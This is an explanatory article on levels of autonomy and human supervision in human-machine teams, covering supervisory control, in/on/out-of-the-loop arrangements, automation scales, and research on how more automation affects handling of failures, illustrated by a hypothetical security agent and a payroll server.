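# Levels of autonomy and human supervision in mixed human-machine teams

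## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system?

In a human-machine team, at least one person works cooperatively with at least one autonomous agent, meaning a computer system that partly governs how it decides, adapts and communicates. *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) uses this definition, which is common in the field. Such teams fly aircraft, move stock around warehouses and, increasingly, defend computer networks. Usually a person remains responsible for what the machine does. Supervision is the work that goes with that responsibility: setting the machine's goals, watching how it performs, and stepping in when it goes wrong.

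### Automation, autonomy, tools and teammates

An automated machine carries out a task by procedures fixed in advance, while an autonomous one has some scope to choose its own actions in situations that nobody scripted. A thermostat that switches on the boiler at 18 degrees is automated. A software agent has autonomy if its owner tells it to keep intruders out of a network and lets it decide which records to read and which accounts to disable. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly distinguishes autonomy by responses to situations that the designers did not explicitly program or anticipate.

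The line between automation and autonomy is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that all these machines run on algorithms, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They still think it reflects a real difference in how people behave. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot, they suggest, would recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot does a rigid job that the pilot can easily verify, while flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed. On this account, the autopilot is a tool and the drone might become a teammate. The comparison is a thought experiment, and pilots may get used to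 drones. Autonomy alone also doesn't make a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues describe a warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people, yet nobody has a social relationship with it. They also note that a robotic baby seal with no autonomy can draw warm responses from people.

It also means little to call a machine autonomous without naming the function it performs on its own. A self-driving car may handle the road alone while its passenger still picks the destination. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separate three things people mean by autonomy, which are the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. These vary independently. A toaster and a landmine are both simple mechanical devices that run without a person once set off, and the landmine is more dangerous entirely because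 of its task. Researchers have built scales to grade how people and machines divide a decision, the best known with ten steps, but a grade also means little unless the function is named.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is the older term for directing a machine without operating it continuously. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define it. In 1983 he chaired a workshop of nine experts on the subject for the US National Research Council, and he and Hennessy edited the results in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984). The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can fill the staff's role between the supervisor and the process. The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift operator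 who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five tasks:

1. **Plan.** Decide what the computer should control, with what subgoals, and when to shut it down.
2. **Instruct.** Program those plans into the computer.
3. **Monitor.** Watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments while it continues.
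4. **Intervene.** Break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another, handle an emergency or carry out repairs.
5. **Learn.** Take from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The tasks happen on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little delay. It takes longer for an intervention to lead to new instructions, and longer still for lessons to reach the planning stage. The person's share of each task depends on the system. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the emergency response to extreme abnormalities, such as inserting boron rods to damp the reaction. Operators then took the follow-up actions, and managed less threatening failures entirely themselves.

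Sheridan did not treat the list as final. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished. Sheridan's essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has "diagnosing" in the same position. This step matters because a supervisor can watch attentively and have full power to intervene, yet still not recognise that anything is wrong.

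Part of the reason is that the supervisor mostly sees the process through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that no one can be aware of every event in a complex, semi-automatic system at once, and that a supervisor with all the information might still be unable to take it in. The supervisor therefore works from a selection of the information. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for the understanding a person builds from that selection, which includes what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Handing work to a machine can erode the awareness a supervisor would need to take the work back. A related hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

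Writers on AI now tend to use the broader term "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, by people an organisation has assigned to the job, that reduces the risks of using an AI system. This can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report, or over several months, as when a developer notices that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. The paper also distinguishes how much an organisation expects of its overseers. The least demanding expectation is that they take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. It is harder to catch errors in a system that appears to be working, and harder still to overrule it only when it is wrong, so that person and machine together do better than either alone.

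### In, on and out of the loop

People most often describe a supervisor's position in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person *in the loop*, the machine waits for someone to approve each action. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, no one takes part while the machine acts. Scharre and Horowitz use these terms for weapons, and IEEE's topic page *Human In The Loop* applies the first two to machine learning and industrial control.

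People disagree most about the middle term, "on the loop". For Scharre and Horowitz, a person on the loop can intervene if the machine malfunctions. The National Academies' glossary applies the phrase to systems that run too fast, or in too great a volume, for people to keep up. Under this definition, no one is expected to step in before an error occurs, and people may only be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. In a 2012 report on armed robots, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

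Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but no human is in the loop when the missile guides itself to the target. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for abandoning the idea altogether because it helped with simple, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness for complex ones and now mainly offers comfort. That criticism is fair when the phrase is used to describe a whole system. For a particular action, though, the phrase is still useful because it specifies what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the action does not proceed without approval, whereas with a human on the loop, it proceeds unless the person intervenes.

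The arrangements therefore require different things of people. Someone in the loop needs the evidence for the particular action, enough time to weigh it before the action becomes pointless, and the authority to approve or refuse. Someone on the loop needs to follow what the machine is doing continuously, because they won't receive a request for approval that alerts them to the action that matters. They have only until the action does damage to stop it, and must have the authority to do so without consulting anyone. When people are out of the loop, these demands fall on whoever set the machine's limits. That person may have had weeks to think, but needed to foresee the situations in which the machine would act and have the authority to accept the consequences of its mistakes.

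*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* gives a more general test with four conditions. The overseer must be able to make a real difference to the outcome, know enough about the situation and the available remedies, be in a fit state to decide and follow through, and intend to reduce the risk. A mere observer fails the test, as does someone whose stop button does not work or whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing so.

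The EU's AI Act now makes some of these demands law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that overseers can, as appropriate, understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and halt them in a safe state. On automation bias, the article requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency.

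### The payroll server

A hypothetical company has a security operations centre, a team that monitors its networks and responds to attacks. Analysts work in shifts, sorting through alerts from security software, most of them harmless, and deciding which ones point to a real intrusion. They also take containment actions, which limit an attack, such as disabling an account or disconnecting a computer. An AI agent works alongside them and can take some of these actions itself.

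At 02:40 on payday, the agent flags the payroll server. The server is rewriting hundreds of files a minute into unreadable form, and an administrator's account has just logged in from an unfamiliar machine. This could be ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can sell back the key, or an engineer working late from a new laptop could have installed backup software that encrypts its copies. The server is due to send the month's wages to the bank at 06:00. Disconnecting it now may save the payroll records and keep an attack from spreading, but if the alarm is false, it may leave the whole staff unpaid.

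Security planners know this conflict well. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, part of a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, covers automatically disabling a system under attack and has organisations consider whether doing so would conflict with the need to keep operating. The machine's side of the case is also realistic. The security company Red Canary describes a function that responds to a severe alert by killing the malicious process and cutting the computer off from the network. That function is automation, because a set trigger leads to set steps. The agent in the payroll case has more scope, because it combines different kinds of evidence and selects a response.

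Suppose first that the analyst on the night shift is in the loop. The agent sends its evidence and a request to disconnect the server, then waits for approval. The analyst can call the engineer and ask about the login. But if the engineer is asleep, or the analyst is busy with another alert, the server stays connected and any ransomware on it keeps encrypting files. The analyst may also have the authority to disconnect a laptop but not the server that runs payroll, in which case the finance director, who is also asleep, has to approve the request.

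With the analyst on the loop, the agent might announce that it will disconnect the server in five minutes unless someone cancels. This is a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action before the machine carries it out. An analyst who already knows about the new backup software can cancel in seconds, but one who doesn't must find out about it within five minutes. If the analyst is away from the desk, the agent disconnects the server as if the analyst had agreed. Under the National Academies' weaker reading, there is no veto window. The analyst discovers that payroll is already offline and has until six o'clock to decide whether to reconnect it, knowing that if the attack was real, reconnecting will let it resume.

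If everyone is out of the loop, the heads of security and finance made the decisive choices weeks earlier, when they agreed the agent's pre-authorised limits (the actions it may take without asking and the conditions for taking them). People still plan, instruct and learn, but they no longer monitor or intervene, at least during the critical minutes. If nobody at that meeting considered payday, a false alarm could leave staff unpaid.

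### A supervisor slower than the machine

The company put an agent on the night shift because it reads records faster than any analyst and does not tire, but these qualities also make it hard to supervise. Scharre and Horowitz found the same problem in defence, where at least 30 countries had systems with human-supervised autonomous modes for attacks that come too quickly for a person to respond. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described it decades earlier in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. And where a computer decides faster, from more data and by more exact criteria, the operator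 cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge more loosely whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if the computer was brought in to make decisions that human judgement was not good enough to make, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

As one remedy, Bainbridge considered making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient. At 02:40, that delay would give the ransomware more time to do damage.

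But Bainbridge's verdict holds only if people can specify the decision fully in advance, and they cannot do that for the payroll decision. The analyst cannot recheck thousands of file changes before the server goes down, and does not have to. The analyst may know something that never reached the agent's data, such as that an engineer mentioned new backup software at lunch, or that the bank will accept a late payment file if someone telephones before seven. Such knowledge is enough to correct a faster machine if the analyst connects it with the alert in time and has the authority to act on it.

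## What do levels of autonomy describe, and are they useful in design?

At 02:40 the payroll agent might ask for the analyst's approval, allow five minutes for a veto, or disconnect the server and report it afterwards. These options are neighbouring steps on the best-known scale of automation, whose ten levels describe how much of a decision the computer has taken over. The scale comes from undersea engineering. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. But a computer could run short routines on a remote-controlled arm, such as taking a nut off a bolt, while a person on the surface planned the work and watched. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control such machines at different degrees of automation.

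### The ten levels

1. The person makes the whole decision and hands it to the computer only to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
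6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

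At level 5, the analyst is in the loop. At level 6, the analyst has a limited time to veto the system's action. Level 7 fits the National Academies' weaker sense of "on the loop".

The steps measure different things. Up to level 7, each step gives the computer more of the decision. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer always acts alone, and the levels differ in whether it informs a human. The numbers also rank the levels without measuring the distance between them, so an agent at level 8 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 4.

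Most people now meet the scale as reworded in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 6 in this version, the person has a restricted time to veto, rather than plenty of time as in the 1978 list. Five minutes to veto in the middle of the night fits the later wording better.

### Four stages instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also made a larger change in their 2000 paper by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and grading the automation of each separately. The 1978 levels mostly concern the third stage. A machine can do a great deal at one stage and almost nothing at another. A weather radar, for example, collects and displays data, but the pilot chooses the route.

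Suppose the company has set the payroll agent to ask before it disconnects anything. Its grades might look like this:

| Stage | The agent's part | The analyst's part | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Chooses which logs and file records to read | Adds what no log contains, such as a remark at lunch about backup software | High |
| Analysing it | Connects the file changes with the unfamiliar login and infers ransomware | Questions the inference, but cannot recheck every file | High |
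| Deciding | Selects disconnection | Approves or refuses | Middle (level 5) |
| Acting | Cuts the server off from the network | Nothing, until someone has to reconnect it | High |

The company could truthfully call this a level 5 system, because the analyst approves the action. A second company uses older software. Its analyst collects the logs by hand, works out what they mean and types in "ransomware". The software looks up the prescribed response, proposes disconnecting the server, and disconnects it if the analyst approves. This is also level 5, but the second analyst has seen the evidence and formed a view of it before the request appears. The first analyst sees what the agent chose to collect, already interpreted. If the agent never read the record showing that an engineer installed backup software at six the previous evening, the first analyst may approve a mistake that the second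 would have caught. Averaging the four grades would hide this difference as much as the single number does.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide design. In their abstract they offer "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills. The designer then weighs the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors, and revises the level if necessary. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Wickens and others later combined stage and level into a single "degree of automation", which rises as the machine does more and as automation extends later in the four stages. Experimenters use this measure to study how people cope when automation fails.

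### A scale for cars and a scale for AI agents

The best-known levels of autonomy are the ones for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes them as J3016, and the US road-safety regulator has adopted them. They describe who drives and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must make the car safe when the automation fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the car is also the fallback within those conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

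The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who watches the road, and the step from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who responds when something goes wrong. The level numbers are a quick way to convey these important differences, but they convey much less about the handover itself. Under the basic Level 3 definition, the system disengages an appropriate time after requesting a takeover, but the definition does not specify how long that is or what happens if the person has fallen asleep.

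Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote J3016's own statement that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. One car can also have several features at different levels. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) points out that a driver who remains responsible for the car can switch cruise control or lane keeping on and off, so the working level may change several times in one journey.

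Designers can grade AI agents on task performance, the agent's role or the user's role, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes as separate bases for a scale. The same word can appear in different places on these scales. For example, "consultant" describes the AI at Level 2 of one scale and the person at Level 3 of another.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by what is left for the user to do. Its running example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

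1. As *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
2. As *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As *consultant*, the user gives preferences and advice while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
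4. As *approver*, the user steps in only when the agent needs something it cannot get for itself, such as a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. As *observer*, the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The difference between the third and fourth roles shows in small decisions. The agent asks a consultant what sort of report would be useful, but for an approver it picks a bullet-pointed format and asks for a yes or no.

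Feng and colleagues' five versions use the same AI model, tools, computer and request, and differ only in the rules for involving the user. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, but it is enough to show that autonomy and capability are separate. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. The payroll company could move its agent from asking to acting by changing one setting, without making it any better at recognising ransomware. Capability still affects which settings are wise. The company can always restrict a good agent, but if it lets a bad one act without asking, it has to accept the agent's mistakes.

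The five-role scale has gaps too. It has no obvious place for a timed veto over a single action, which is level 6 in the 1978 list. The observer's off-switch is a poor substitute because it stops all the agent's work and would not put the payroll server back online.

Measuring the levels is also harder than defining them. Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluations", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers add more help each round until it reaches a target success rate. The least help that suffices determines its level. But the help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability. An agent that disconnects the wrong servers without asking would fail the first round, and might get a low autonomy grade because it is incompetent. A company deciding whether to leave it running overnight would want to know that it acts without asking.

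### What the number leaves out

In its 2012 report to the Pentagon, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board supported using more autonomy but opposed organising it by levels. In a passage that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes, the board called levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. One difficulty is that a drone can have different levels for different functions, and these may change during a flight. The board preferred to speak of functions and, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits.

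Airlines reached a similar conclusion after using levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US aviation regulator on several airlines that had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations, so the airlines concluded that the single scale of levels in their policies did not exist. They rewrote the policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. This is better evidence than most in the debate, because the airlines initially favoured levels and changed their minds after training crews and flying under those policies.

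A level can also leave out the person's work. Canellas and Haga observe that the names of the J3016 levels, from "Driver Assistance" to "Full Driving Automation", describe only what the car does. They call the result "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and the driver gets the rest, whether or not it makes a sensible job. They compare the Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person project whose teammate has all the instructions. The teammate may stop at any moment without warning, and the other person must then finish the work and take the blame if it fails. The criticism fits the names better than the standard's full text, which does require the Level 2 driver to supervise, decide when the automation is appropriate, and take over at once when necessary. However, the definition does not cover how the car should help the driver do these things.

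The 1978 scale had less of this fault. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich (2018), in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, point out that Sheridan and Verplank modelled the work of both parties. For each level, the original table listed who requests the options, who selects an action, who approves it, who starts it and who tells whom. The version that became popular kept only the one-line descriptions. A designer working from it could settle on level 5 without writing down what the analyst needs to approve anything.

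Even the full table would not show how the two should interact. Jamieson and Skraaning had this problem when they helped plan the operation of highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether an agent should address one crew member or the whole control room. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels. The payroll company faces the second question too. If the agent's request goes to a shared channel, someone in finance may see it and mention that the bank will accept a late file, which could matter more than whether the agent is at level 5 or 6. Johnson and colleagues want designers to start from such dependencies between people and machines and use them to decide what to automate.

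### The 2018 dispute

Their paper was one of about a dozen in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop levels as a research tool, opened the issue by conceding that experiments on them had given conflicting results. Kaber wanted more detailed levels, with a description of how each one affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness. Kaber argued that designers should keep using the existing levels until something better was available.

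Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep a theory that predicts poorly, and that 65 years was long enough to wait for it to improve. They doubted that designers could calculate which level to choose, because they would need data on how people perform with that particular design. They quoted a 1985 judgment that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". They also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, though the speaker's technical group had by then discussed the idea at five or six meetings.

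Other researchers defended levels, but not all for the same purpose. Mica Endsley, best known for her work on situation awareness, thought levels had some use but wanted a model that covered more of the design. In her alternative, which Kaber (2019) summarises in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, the level is one variable alongside the interface and the way the person and the automation interact. The designer still picks a level, but also makes several other choices that may matter as much.

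Wickens (2017) made the strongest defence of levels in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The model describes a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. If that holds outside the laboratory, a designer can predict something useful from the degree of automation alone. Jamieson and Skraaning denied that evidence from professionals in realistic settings supported the trade-off, and experiments can settle that question.

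Sheridan's reply conceded the most. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as writing that making a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan also said the levels were never meant as a prescription for design, and that he gave the regulator's categories for cars as an example of levels that do not suit their context. Yet eighteen years earlier, in 2000, Sheridan had co-authored a model that was presented as an objective basis for the same decisions. The 1978 list may well have been only a description, but critics were right to judge the 2000 model as a design tool.

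Only Wickens, then, argued that designers can derive results from levels. Endsley kept levels as one choice among several, and Sheridan no longer expected a formula. The critics have the stronger argument about design. If designers know only that an agent is at level 5, they know almost nothing about how to build the screen where the analyst will approve its requests.

### Describing and authorising

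Levels are still used despite the criticism. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its five levels onto the 1978 scale. People evidently need a short way to say how much a machine may do, and a rough scale can be good enough. Carmakers and regulators, for example, can use J3016 to classify a vehicle without describing its software.

Levels of autonomy work less well for the public. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". These labels omit most of the engineering detail but tell the person in the front seat what they need to know. Similarly, the night analyst needs to know whether the agent will wait for an answer.

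Levels are also useful for deciding what an agent may do on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to help companies sort their AI agents by risk, with stricter controls for agents that have more autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. The certificate would need renewing if the tools or setting changed. This is sensible, because permission to act alone on a test machine should not extend to a payroll server.

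For the same reason, a permission has to name the action as well as the level. The payroll company might let its agent disconnect laptops at level 7 but require level 5 for any server that handles money. Staff could understand that rule quickly, and an auditor could check the agent's records against it. The company would still have to decide what evidence the agent must send with its request, who answers if the analyst is busy, how long the agent waits while files are being lost, and who may reconnect the server before wages are due.

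## Does more automation make people worse at handling its failures?

An analyst who approves each of the payroll agent's requests at least looks at every suspected attack. If the company lets the agent act alone, the same analyst may go a year without tracing an intrusion by hand, then have to do it when the agent fails. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice.

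Bainbridge's example comes from process plants, where operators sometimes have to change the level of a process, such as by raising its temperature. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like the beginner, and may not know whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy control. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

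### Attention, bias, awareness and skill

The argument combines several problems that develop at different speeds, and loss of attention is the fastest. Bainbridge says people can keep their attention on an uneventful display for only half an hour, a limit she took from vigilance experiments published in 1950. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Planting extra computer failures would give operators more to notice, but it would also teach them to distrust the computer.

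Automation bias can affect even someone who is paying attention. The analyst may miss an attack because the agent raised no alert, or disconnect a healthy server because the agent recommended it, even with the backup schedule open on the next screen. Better machines may make this worse. In a field experiment described by Harvard D3, Dell'Acqua randomly assigned AI of differing quality to 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. The experiment measured how carefully people check a machine, but nothing broke down during the task, so it didn't test how well they recover when a machine fails.

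Situation awareness takes time to build. People who run a process by hand keep in mind its current state, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst who first hears of the payroll server at 02:40 has had no such preparation. Automation can also hide early signs of trouble, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady until the fault is beyond control.

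Skill fades more slowly. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Analysts hired after the agent arrives would likewise lack experience of doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

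Most experiments on automation failure have been short. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect wandering attention, bias and lost awareness, but it can hardly show a skill fading over a year.

### The lumberjack effect

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely reason for the low awareness was that people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the computer's answers. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness and manual performance best, which suggested that designers should aim for those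 levels.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a compatible result from a weapons task. The computer either handled the whole attack or only found and identified the target, leaving the pilot to decide whether to fire. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a monitoring task.

Other experiments found no such cost, and a few found that awareness improved with automation. In 2014 a group including Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* summarises the result as a trade-off. A higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but it reduces awareness and makes performance worse when the automation fails. The paper calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the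 higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. Without ties, the formula is

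τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the condition with more automation had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower one. Tau runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Two pairs agree, none disagree, and the version of the formula that allows for ties gives 0.82.

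| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the clearest of these results. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The average for awareness only just reached statistical significance and the average for workload was borderline, even though the tests looked for effects only in the predicted direction. Ranks also discard the size of an effect, so a half-second delay counts as much as a wrecked plant if both differences are significant. The meta-analysis therefore shows that failures tend to go worse with more automation, but not how much worse.

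The researchers saw the greatest danger where automation moves from analysing the situation to selecting the action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They reasoned that people keep the situation in mind when they choose the action themselves. This would favour an agent that lays out the evidence about the payroll server and leaves the analyst to decide what to do. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same small team, two of whose members also worked on the meta-analysis.

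The pooled results gave no support to aiming for the middle, since every step up in automation seemed to add some risk.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In their 2018 critique of levels of automation as a design tool, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours might not carry over to complex work. They reviewed the other four experiments and found little sign of the trade-off. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect.

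*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a 2002 experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures with a computer system that automated the work to four different degrees. In a routine test of the pressure relief system, 16 small pilot valves opened and closed in turn. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The same fault mattered again during a plant disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown.

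If the lumberjack effect held, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the level of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload, and that awareness rose with automation. But their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), show that operators felt further out of the loop and rated their cooperation with the system lower as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not fallen, and later suggested that operators might have answered this way because they were unused to the new system or disliked it.

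The slides describe three other simulator studies. In one, also from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without detectably reducing awareness or performance during failures, but most of the participants were engineers working alone. In another, from 2009, automation took a plant from cold start to half power and prompted the operators for help when something failed. Specialists reviewed 17 episodes in which the operators had probably lost track, but the expected decline in performance did not appear. The third, from 1998, gave ambiguous results. Specialists had graded its six scenarios by level of automation, but when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the grades against what the automatic devices had done, different calculations supported almost any grade.

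Tao compared nuclear emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but operators' awareness fell. Awareness rose in Jamieson and Skraaning's study, so nuclear work alone does not explain that rise.

### What counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test, mainly because the procedure system had not failed. It kept working as designed when the valve stuck, and a good system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the procedure system would have crashed or recommended a wrong step. They also pointed out that the study had not measured routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference.

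They also objected to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed.

Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the larger analysis's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, at 0.94. This largely addresses the complaint about too few crews, at least for effects of that size, but the analysis still lacks a measure of routine performance.

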